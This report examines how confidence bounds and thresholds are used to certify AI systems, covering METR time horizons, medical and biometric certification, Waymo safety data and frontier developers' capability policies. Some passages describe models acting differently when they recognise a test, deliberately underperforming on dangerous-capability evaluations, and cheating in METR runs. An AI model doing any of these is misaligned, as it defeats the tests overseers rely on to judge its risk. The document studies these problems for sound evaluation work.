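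In March 2026, METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much the results depend on such choices. The table shows his estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

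If a policy set a threshold of 8 hours, the first analysis would put the model above it and the other three would put it below. Barry stresses that the adjustment for errors in the task lengths is very uncertain. Changing only the shape of the curve moved the estimate by a factor of about 1.5 and the horizon for 80 per cent success by a factor of 2.

With the standard curve, better performance can lower a model's estimated horizon. When Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failure on an easy task, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

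Reasonable alternatives mostly stayed inside METR's 95 per cent intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The intervals are this wide because METR recalculates the horizon on many random resamples of task families, tasks and attempts. This resampling accounts for the choice of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty, but not for the choice of curve.

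For some older models, METR's intervals were too narrow to cover the effect of choosing a different curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. The new curves substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's intervals. The new curves also predicted results on unseen task families better than the old ones on all 12 measures. For the most capable models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

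Their analysis also shows how dependent repeated runs are. All of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent.

An assessor can protect against a poor choice of model by fixing the main analysis in advance, checking it on unseen data, and reporting whether the finding holds under other reasonable choices. These steps are especially important when a decision relies on one end of the interval, as when METR uses an upper bound in a risk assessment.

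### Reporting only the attempt that passes

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system, all exactly at the limit and each with a 5 per cent chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40 per cent. If the developer submits only that version, it will still report 95 per cent confidence. The version's estimated failure rate will also be too low. If each version has a true failure rate of 5 per cent and gets 200 trials, there is a 73 per cent chance that the best one fails 6 times or fewer, an estimated rate of at most 3 per cent.

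With a Bonferroni correction for ten attempts, each version would need 104 clean trials instead of 59, or 1,040 in total. It usually takes fewer trials to use the first round only to choose a version, then test that version once on new cases and count only that final test as evidence. With 59 trials for each of the ten versions and 59 for the final test, the total is 649.

Trying different grading rules, subsets of questions or statistical models on the same data also counts as making several attempts. Barry tried 11 alternative curves and published all the results, but a developer could publish only the most convenient one. The results of such attempts are correlated, so the chance of a false pass is usually below 40 per cent, but it can still be well above 5 per cent. Choosing when to stop testing also raises this chance unless the tester uses a sequential method.

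A developer who reports the upper bound can compare one result with several thresholds without a correction. A bound of 4.81 per cent supports the claims that the rate is below 5, 6 and 10 per cent, and all three are true unless the true rate is above the bound.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for multiple tests, but only for tests the developer discloses. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, asks evaluators who refine their method between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A regulator could go further and require developers to register a certification test before running it.

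### When the test differs from use

None of these corrections helps if the cases in the test are unlike those in use. Suppose a system fails in 20 per cent of hard cases and 1 per cent of easy ones. Its failure rate will be 2.9 per cent in a test where a tenth of the cases are hard, but 6.7 per cent in use if three tenths of the cases there are hard. An assessor who knows the real mix can weight the results to match it, or draw the test cases from records of actual use.

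A test may differ from deployment in less obvious ways than its share of hard cases. Princeton University researchers, in a comment to NIST based on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, cite growing reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their performance in deployment. A model may also have seen the test questions in training, which can raise its score without making it better at new ones. The international network recommends keeping questions or answers private, and NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

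The system can also change after certification. An interval applies to the version, settings and instructions that the assessor tested. A developer that changes any of these needs a new test, or evidence that the change does not matter.

A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of requests in use, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 per cent of test prompts. Its measured failure rate is 2 per cent. With 20 failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 2.9 per cent, less than a third of the rate in use. A larger test would only bring the bound closer to 2 per cent.

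Adding different kinds of test may not solve this problem. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model can also deliberately perform below its ability, or the testers may fail to find the prompts that bring out its best work. In its guidance, the international network therefore tells evaluators to experiment with ways of drawing out a model's abilities, but warns that they can overfit their methods to the test.

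Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, gave an early formal treatment of missed capabilities. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and treat the highest level that testers detect as a lower bound on what the model can do. If *r*(*u*) is the rate at which tests detect danger at level *u*, the probability that testers miss a model that has passed the threshold *y*\* and reached level *y* is

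$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is level 5 and the model being tested has reached level 10. If the detection rate is a constant 0.5, the tests have about an 8 per cent chance of missing the crossing. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built good tests for more dangerous abilities, that chance rises to 41 per cent. In a scenario where the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, Bova and colleagues put the chance above 80 per cent. The detection rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that tests never give false alarms.

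The later calculations by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi and by Kaur apply to tests of a given size, but they still depend on how well the test brings out what the model can do. If an assessor knew that a test revealed only half the failures that would occur in use, they would need 119 clean trials instead of 59 to certify a 5 per cent limit. But the assessor cannot learn that share from the clean trials.

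## How have AI medical devices, biometric systems and automated vehicles been judged against thresholds?

Regulators and certifiers judge AI products with the same statistics as other products, but the strength of the evidence they require varies widely. An AI eye test was authorised in the US after a trial that had to show it detects more than 75 per cent of cases, although the trial's published summary gives the threshold as 85 per cent. Fingerprint and face readers can earn an industry certificate at 80 per cent confidence instead of the usual 95. Waymo's driverless cars carried passengers for years before there were enough data for a firm comparison with human drivers. Their record now shows far fewer injuries, but it doesn't yet show whether they reduce deaths.

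### The eye test that had to beat 75 per cent

Many trials of medical devices have no control group. Instead, the maker and the FDA agree on a performance goal, a fixed figure that the device must beat. The null hypothesis is that the device does not beat the goal, so the device succeeds only if the lower confidence bound on its performance is above that figure. Makers plan these trials assuming that their device is comfortably better than the goal.

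In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary-care clinics (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs, and a specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed images to establish who had the disease. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and held the results until the trial ended.

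The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, with a lower confidence bound of 81.1 per cent.

According to the paper's abstract, the system exceeded a sensitivity endpoint of 85 per cent. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' device database entry *IDx-DR*, also gives 85 per cent as the "performance threshold". But a lower bound of 81.1 per cent does not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85 per cent. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85 per cent would detect 173 or more of 198 cases about one time in five.

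The null value for sensitivity, given in the paper's methods section, was 75 per cent. The 85 per cent figure was the alternative hypothesis, which planners use to choose the sample size.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Null value | 75% | 77.5% |
| Alternative value, reported as the threshold | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| One-sided 97.5% lower bound | 81.1% | 86.5% |
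| Shown to be above the null value? | yes | yes |
| Shown to be above the alternative value? | no | yes |

The sample size fits this reading. Abràmoff and colleagues planned for at least 149 people with the disease. With that many, a system with a true sensitivity of 85 per cent has about an 85 per cent chance of being shown to exceed 75 per cent. Its chance of being shown to exceed 85 per cent would be at most 2.5 per cent, which is too low to justify a trial.

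Their worst-case analysis supports the same conclusion. The reading centre could not grade 40 people, so Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 per cent, with an interval from 76.7 to 84.2, and they concluded that the trial would still have succeeded. That is correct for a goal of 75 per cent, but it would be wrong for a goal of 85 because the whole interval is below 85.

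With 198 diseased participants, a system has to detect 161 of them (81 per cent) to show that its sensitivity is above 75 per cent, and 179 (90 per cent) to show that it is above 85 per cent. IDx-DR therefore passed the test that its makers and the FDA had agreed on, but the trial did not show that its sensitivity was above 85 per cent, although the abstract could suggest this to a reader.

The main result also leaves out 33 people whose photographs were too poor for IDx-DR to assess. Ten of them had the disease. If those ten counted as missed cases, sensitivity would be 83.2 per cent, which is still above 75 per cent. Counting them that way is probably too harsh, because under the FDA's labelling clinics should retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist.

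Some evidence suggests that 75 per cent was a reasonable goal. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, measured against the same grading scale. The FDA also noted that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people whose disease already threatened their sight, though with so few cases the interval runs from 86.2 to 99.9 per cent.

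The FDA's authorisation created a new category of device, with rules for later products of the same kind. Makers must report a confidence interval for each performance measure and justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. The rules set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the performance goal is still set separately for each trial. A trial's headline threshold may differ from its null value, so comparing two such devices requires the null value from each trial.

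### Fingerprints and faces at 80 per cent confidence

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that sets standards for signing in without a password. It certifies the fingerprint, face and other readers that unlock an account, as well as software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) limits how often a system may let in the wrong person (a false accept) or keep out the right one (a false reject). Accredited laboratories also test how often a fake, such as a printed photograph or a moulded finger, fools the system.

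| Certificate | Minimum test subjects | False accepts | False rejects | Fakes accepted, per type of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Sign-in, BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| Sign-in, BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Sign-in, BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Identity check, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Identity check, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7% (photographed document) or 5% (digital image) | 7% |

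(Several fingers or both eyes of one person can count as separate subjects, so 123 people are enough for the 245. One clause assigns the 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent limits to different BioLevels from those in the table. The clause is probably a mistake, because 25 subjects are far too few to support a limit of 0.01 per cent.)

For false accepts and false rejects, the system passes if the one-sided 80 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit. This is a presumption of non-compliance, but a weak one, because a system whose true error rate is at the limit would nominally pass one time in five.

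Laboratories calculate the bound by bootstrapping, which accounts for the similarity between one person's attempts. A computer draws 245 subjects at random from the original 245, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each subject drawn, it also redraws the attempts and the people they are compared with. It then calculates the error rate, and repeats the whole process at least 1,000 times. The bound is the value that 80 per cent of the resulting error rates fall below.

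FIDO simulated a test in which 245 subjects each make 5 attempts and the laboratory compares every attempt with the other 244 people, giving 298,900 comparisons. A system exactly at the 0.01 per cent limit would make about 30 false accepts. To pass, a system could make at most 23 false accepts at 80 per cent confidence, or 17 at 95 per cent.

In this simulation the rule is stricter than it sounds, because the resampling exaggerates the variation between tests. FIDO scattered the errors at random, so a system at the limit would make 23 or fewer errors about 12 per cent of the time, rather than 20 per cent. In real tests a few people may account for most of the errors, which may raise the risk of a false pass.

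If a test produces no errors, the upper bound at 80 per cent confidence has a simpler formula: 1.61 divided by the number of trials, instead of the usual 3. With 25 subjects and no false rejects, the bound is 6.4 per cent, just inside the 7 per cent limit. At 95 per cent confidence it would be 11.3 per cent, and meeting the limit would take 42 subjects without a false reject.

The same 25 people form 300 pairs, which FIDO counts as 300 trials for false accepts. This gives a bound of 0.54 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. The count overstates the amount of independent evidence because the pairs overlap. A person whose face resembles many others would appear in 24 of them, but a sample of 25 could easily include no such person.

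FIDO defends its limits by arguing that vendors aim to do much better than required so that they don't fail by bad luck. That is plausible for a company that pays for each test and loses sales if it fails. But the argument relies on vendors' incentives, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell a system that is far inside the limit from one that barely passed.

The test with fakes doesn't use a confidence bound. Fifteen subjects try 14 types of fake, and the laboratory compares the measured success rate of each type with the 7 per cent limit. FF News reports that a product from ELAN let in fewer than 1 per cent of fakes over 2,100 attempts, which would fit 150 attempts with each type. With 150 attempts, a type of fake can succeed 10 times and stay within the limit, but the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate would be about 11 per cent. A system whose true rate for one type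 is exactly 7 per cent has roughly an even chance of passing on that type. Comparing the upper bound with the limit instead would hardly matter for ELAN's product, because its overall rate was so far below the limit.

The FIDO Alliance reverses the burden of proof in an optional test for differences between demographic groups. A system passes if its false-reject rate is below 6 per cent for every age, gender and skin-tone group. FIDO set this limit slightly above the overall limit of 5 per cent so that a group would seldom appear worse off than the rest when it was not. Some groups may have only 50 or so members, so the test could easily miss a moderate disadvantage.

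### Driving 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated that an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than US drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

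Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost that distance. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares the total with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance on similar streets.

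The table gives approximate counts derived from Waymo's published figures. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method for counts of rare events to Waymo's crashes, treating the human rate as known.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
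| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Head-on, airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | 31% | 31% increase to 68% reduction |

The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets. The finding for serious crashes would be in doubt only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high. The result for head-on crashes is inconclusive because there were so few.

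Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

Fatal crashes are also so rare that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse them separately, according to Clubic's French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Even if nobody had died, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above RAND's figure of 1.09. If each of the three most serious crashes had killed one person, the bound would be 2.9. RAND's figure is also an average for all US roads, including freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

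The human benchmark is the weakest part of the injury comparison. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of crashes that people don't report to the police, but its confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in that estimate. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on the adjustment.

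An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found similar results over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent for Waymo.

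The IIHS researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, they counted only 22 per cent of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles. Waymo's advantage would have disappeared if they had counted roughly 70 per cent. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

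A record built up over several years also mixes old and new software, but Waymo now drives enough to check recent versions separately. It added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes had happened in those months, that would be significantly fewer than 11.

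Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so none of this applies to freeways. In November 2026 California suspended the company's driverless freeway service after one car drove into a construction zone and another tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the state's motor vehicle department called the operations an imminent hazard to public safety. The department acted on repeated incidents of the same kind, without waiting for a statistically significant difference in crash rates. That is reasonable when the incidents reveal a specific fault, since a statistical test would require exposing many more people to it.

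Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and treats its crash data as a check after the fact. It has little choice, because by RAND's arithmetic it would need hundreds of millions of miles to show safety from crash data, and a company can't collect that many before it deploys.

### A proposed certificate for AI systems

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a general certificate that a developer could earn before deployment. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer or an outside assessor then samples the system's behaviour under those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability.

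Separating the two stages is valuable. In the first, an authority must publicly make the political decision of how much risk to accept before anyone sees the results. An assessor can run the second without access to the system's inner workings, and can repeat it after an update.

The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts with one input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with small random changes, such as added glare. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate the probability that a score will be high enough to cause a mistake.

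Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 means a mistake. That cutoff is six standard deviations above the average, so under a bell curve the probability of a mistake is about one in a billion. RoMA can produce this estimate from a modest number of samples, none of them near 0.50.

The figure is accurate only if the assumed curve holds far beyond the data. If the scores followed a distribution with the same average and spread but slightly heavier tails (Student's *t* with 10 degrees of freedom), the probability would be about 27 in a million, or 27,000 times higher. RoMA checks for normality with the Anderson-Darling test, whose null hypothesis is that the scores are normal. The scores therefore pass unless there is strong evidence against normality, which a small sample is less likely to provide.

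Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed, which often happens when the changes are random typing errors in a language model's input text. They say the assessor can instead test every possible input, which is feasible only for very small problems, or narrow the conditions until the scores look normal and mark the rest as uncertified. Narrowing the conditions may exclude the dangerous ones. It also undermines the first stage, because the test data would then help decide what the certificate covers.

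gRoMA extends the method to a whole category by averaging RoMA's results over many inputs. It adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of *t* and a permitted error of α, the number of inputs needed is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^{2}}$$

A margin of 1 percentage point at 99 per cent confidence requires about 23,000 inputs. That is manageable, but halving the margin quadruples the number of inputs needed.

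Levy and Perl's main example is a camera system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They borrow a limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation and divide it among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, weighted by how often each occurs. The example illustrates the procedure and includes no test results.

A real system seems unlikely to pass. A margin of one in a billion would require about 2.3 billion billion images, even if RoMA found no risk in any of them. Counting failures directly would take about 4.6 billion failure-free trials at the same confidence, without assuming normality. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and may cause systems that are safe enough to fail.

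There is also a mismatch of units. The limit is per hour, but gRoMA estimates the probability that a change to an image causes a mistake. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a risk of one in a billion per image could add up to about one in 10,000 per hour. (A single misread image need not stop the car from braking, so the true risk could be much lower.)

A more basic limitation is that gRoMA samples only images that the system classifies correctly. A system that missed 5 per cent of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still receive the certificate if it was stable on the other 95 per cent. Because the certificate measures only robustness, an assessor would need a separate test of accuracy.

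The method is more promising for looser limits. In one check on character changes in text, RoMA's estimates were 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, against true values of 94.61 and 93.84. An error of 0.17 points matters little if the limit is 5 per cent, but it is more than a million times the size of a one-in-a-billion limit.

### What the EU AI Act quantifies

Levy and Perl designed their certificate partly to fill a gap in the European Union's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable, and to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

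The Act requires thresholds but doesn't set them, and it has no general rule on sample size, confidence level or what to do when the confidence interval contains the threshold. A provider whose hiring system got 45 of 50 test applications right could therefore declare an accuracy of 90 per cent and meet a threshold of 88 per cent on the point estimate alone, unless a technical standard or an assessor required more.

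The Act does set a number for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. This threshold avoids most of the statistical difficulties because a developer can calculate how much computing it used without sampling the model's behaviour. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

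## How do frontier AI developers and evaluators handle capability and safety thresholds?

Developers of the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, often add safeguards when they can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is harmless. But the developers write most of these rules themselves and can change them, and the main frameworks set no confidence level. The approach worked well while models were clearly too weak to be dangerous. In 2026, evaluators began to run out of tests hard enough to show that a model hadn't crossed a threshold.

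### Why most capability thresholds are in words

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will strengthen its safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 around such thresholds. A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. A safety threshold limits the risk that remains with safeguards in place, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a filter.

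A filter's failure rate is a proportion, so the binomial methods apply to it. Capability thresholds are harder to express as numbers because they describe effects in the world. Whether a model would give an amateur "significant" help depends on the amateur, what a search engine already offers, and what counts as significant. Evaluators can measure only something narrower, such as a score on a set of questions. They must then infer the true score from a sample of answers, and the capability from the true score. A confidence interval covers only the first inference, and the second relies on expert judgement.

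Showing that a model has reached a threshold is a different task from showing that it has not, and an inconclusive result does neither. A developer with inconclusive results can truthfully write that its tests "did not show" a dangerous capability, so that phrase is not evidence of safety.

### How METR ruled out a capability in 2025

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, is a rare attempt to rule out dangerous capabilities with explicit numbers. METR asked whether, within six months, OpenAI could develop AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or AI that can acquire resources and survive on its own while evading shutdown.

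METR first estimated the model's time horizon for 50 per cent success at 162 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

METR then projected this figure forward. It resampled the data many times, each time calculating the model's horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving. It started the projected growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

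A simpler calculation shows roughly how cautious this is. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. The projection covers about seven months, including the 60-day head start. Over that time, a horizon of 2.7 hours would grow to 5.4 hours at the slower rate and 9.1 hours at the faster one. Most of the remaining gap to 13 hours 25 minutes is an allowance for uncertainty.

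Finally, METR compared the projection with a level of 20 hours. It believed that most reasonable projections would stay below this level, and that either danger would require a higher one. The 20-hour level therefore worked like the acceptance limit in a test with a guard band, except that METR did not say where the danger threshold was. METR argued that an AI which fails half of all 20-hour tasks needs close supervision. If checking and correcting the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, the work can't go ten times faster. METR had also found that AI agents did worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks.

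This reasoning presumes danger, so neither METR nor OpenAI could have gained from poor data.

The finding still rested on several judgements. METR found that the model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs and counted those runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the top of the interval from about 6 hours to 10. The projected bound was 2.3 times the top of the original interval, and multiplying 10 hours by the same factor gives 23 hours, which is above the 20-hour level. This scaling is rough, and METR held that the difference would not change its conclusions. Counting the runs as failures was reasonable, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the task, but the margin was thinner than it appears from the headline figures.

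METR had few direct observations near 20 hours. It tested the model and an earlier version on two longer tasks, and both versions failed all five attempts at each task. Five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent, just below the 50 per cent that defines the horizon.

METR also relied on unverified statements from OpenAI, including one that training had not suppressed the relevant abilities. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

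### Running out of hard tasks

METR can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails at enough tasks. To estimate the longest time horizon its 2025 tasks could measure, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent achieved on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR could therefore use the tasks to show that a model's horizon was far below 20 hours, but not to reliably measure a horizon close to 20 hours.

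Within months, models were close. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the interval was as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. METR then added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

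| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Finding against a 20-hour level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | below it, and projected to stay below for six months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | inconclusive |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | inconclusive |

The two later results are inconclusive even before any projection. Mythos Preview's estimate in spring 2026 was above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had forecast as a worst case for April. This does not refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks, but it is a reason to distrust upper bounds that assume a steady trend.

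Repeating the same tasks would not have narrowed these intervals much, because the tests contained too few tasks that the models couldn't do. Horizons are even harder to measure at stricter standards of reliability. METR wrote in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations that measuring a horizon for 99 per cent success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The human times that define the scale are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

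METR responded in November with new tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some would take people far longer than the old tasks, and others are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

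Failures like these let evaluators set upper bounds again, at least for work that requires judgement. But the new tasks also add uncertainty, because evaluators can no longer score every answer automatically and the times humans need for the longest tasks are estimates.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had a similar problem with biology. When it released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

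Quick tests are useful mainly when a model fails them. If a dangerous model would pass a test 99 per cent of the time and a harmless one 90 per cent of the time, a fail divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 10, while a pass multiplies them by only 1.1. Once every new model passes, the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

Anthropic looked for stronger evidence, including from a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

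In these doubtful cases Anthropic took the precaution of activating stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. This is the strict rule for an interval that contains the threshold, and the developer bears the burden of the extra safeguards. Anthropic found that the same evidence was of little use for persuading other companies and governments to act, who were in effect presuming safety until danger was proved.

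Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report that assesses overall risk, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic says it made these changes because one company might find it impossible to implement the safeguards for later thresholds alone.

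In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned promises that people had relied on, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he calls the new version a plan of action whose central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine than they would have with only a finding that a model is below a threshold. But a decision rule protects against wishful thinking only if it binds the developer before it sees the results, and version 3 binds Anthropic less than earlier versions did.

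### Measuring how much a model helps

An uplift study is the most direct way to test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers give one group of non-experts access to the model and another group only public tools, then compare their results. The researchers must define in advance who counts as a non-expert, what the comparison group may use, how experts will score the work, and how large an improvement matters. Past studies have made these choices differently, so their results are hard to compare.

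The decision rule matters because a model can provide some uplift without providing material uplift. Suppose that 18 of 100 people succeed with public tools and 30 of 100 succeed with the model, and that the researchers define material uplift as 10 percentage points. The measured difference is 12 points, with a 90 per cent interval from about 2 to 22. The study shows that the model helps, but leaves open whether the help is material. If the success rates stayed the same, the researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to show material uplift.

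A high score by people using the model can also mislead. Experts might rate the work of people using the model as equal to a professional's, but if people with public tools do nearly as well, the model has added little. A model may add little when people start from scratch but a lot when they revise an existing plan, so researchers need to estimate the two effects separately.

A study that covers four areas of risk and two kinds of help makes eight comparisons, which raises the chance of at least one false finding of material uplift. Researchers can treat a first positive result as a screening signal and confirm it with new data. A developer can add safeguards while waiting for confirmation, since a screening signal may justify a precaution without justifying a public claim that the threshold has been crossed.

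### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic has one numerical threshold. The company plans to have tighter security and internal monitoring by the time AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers.

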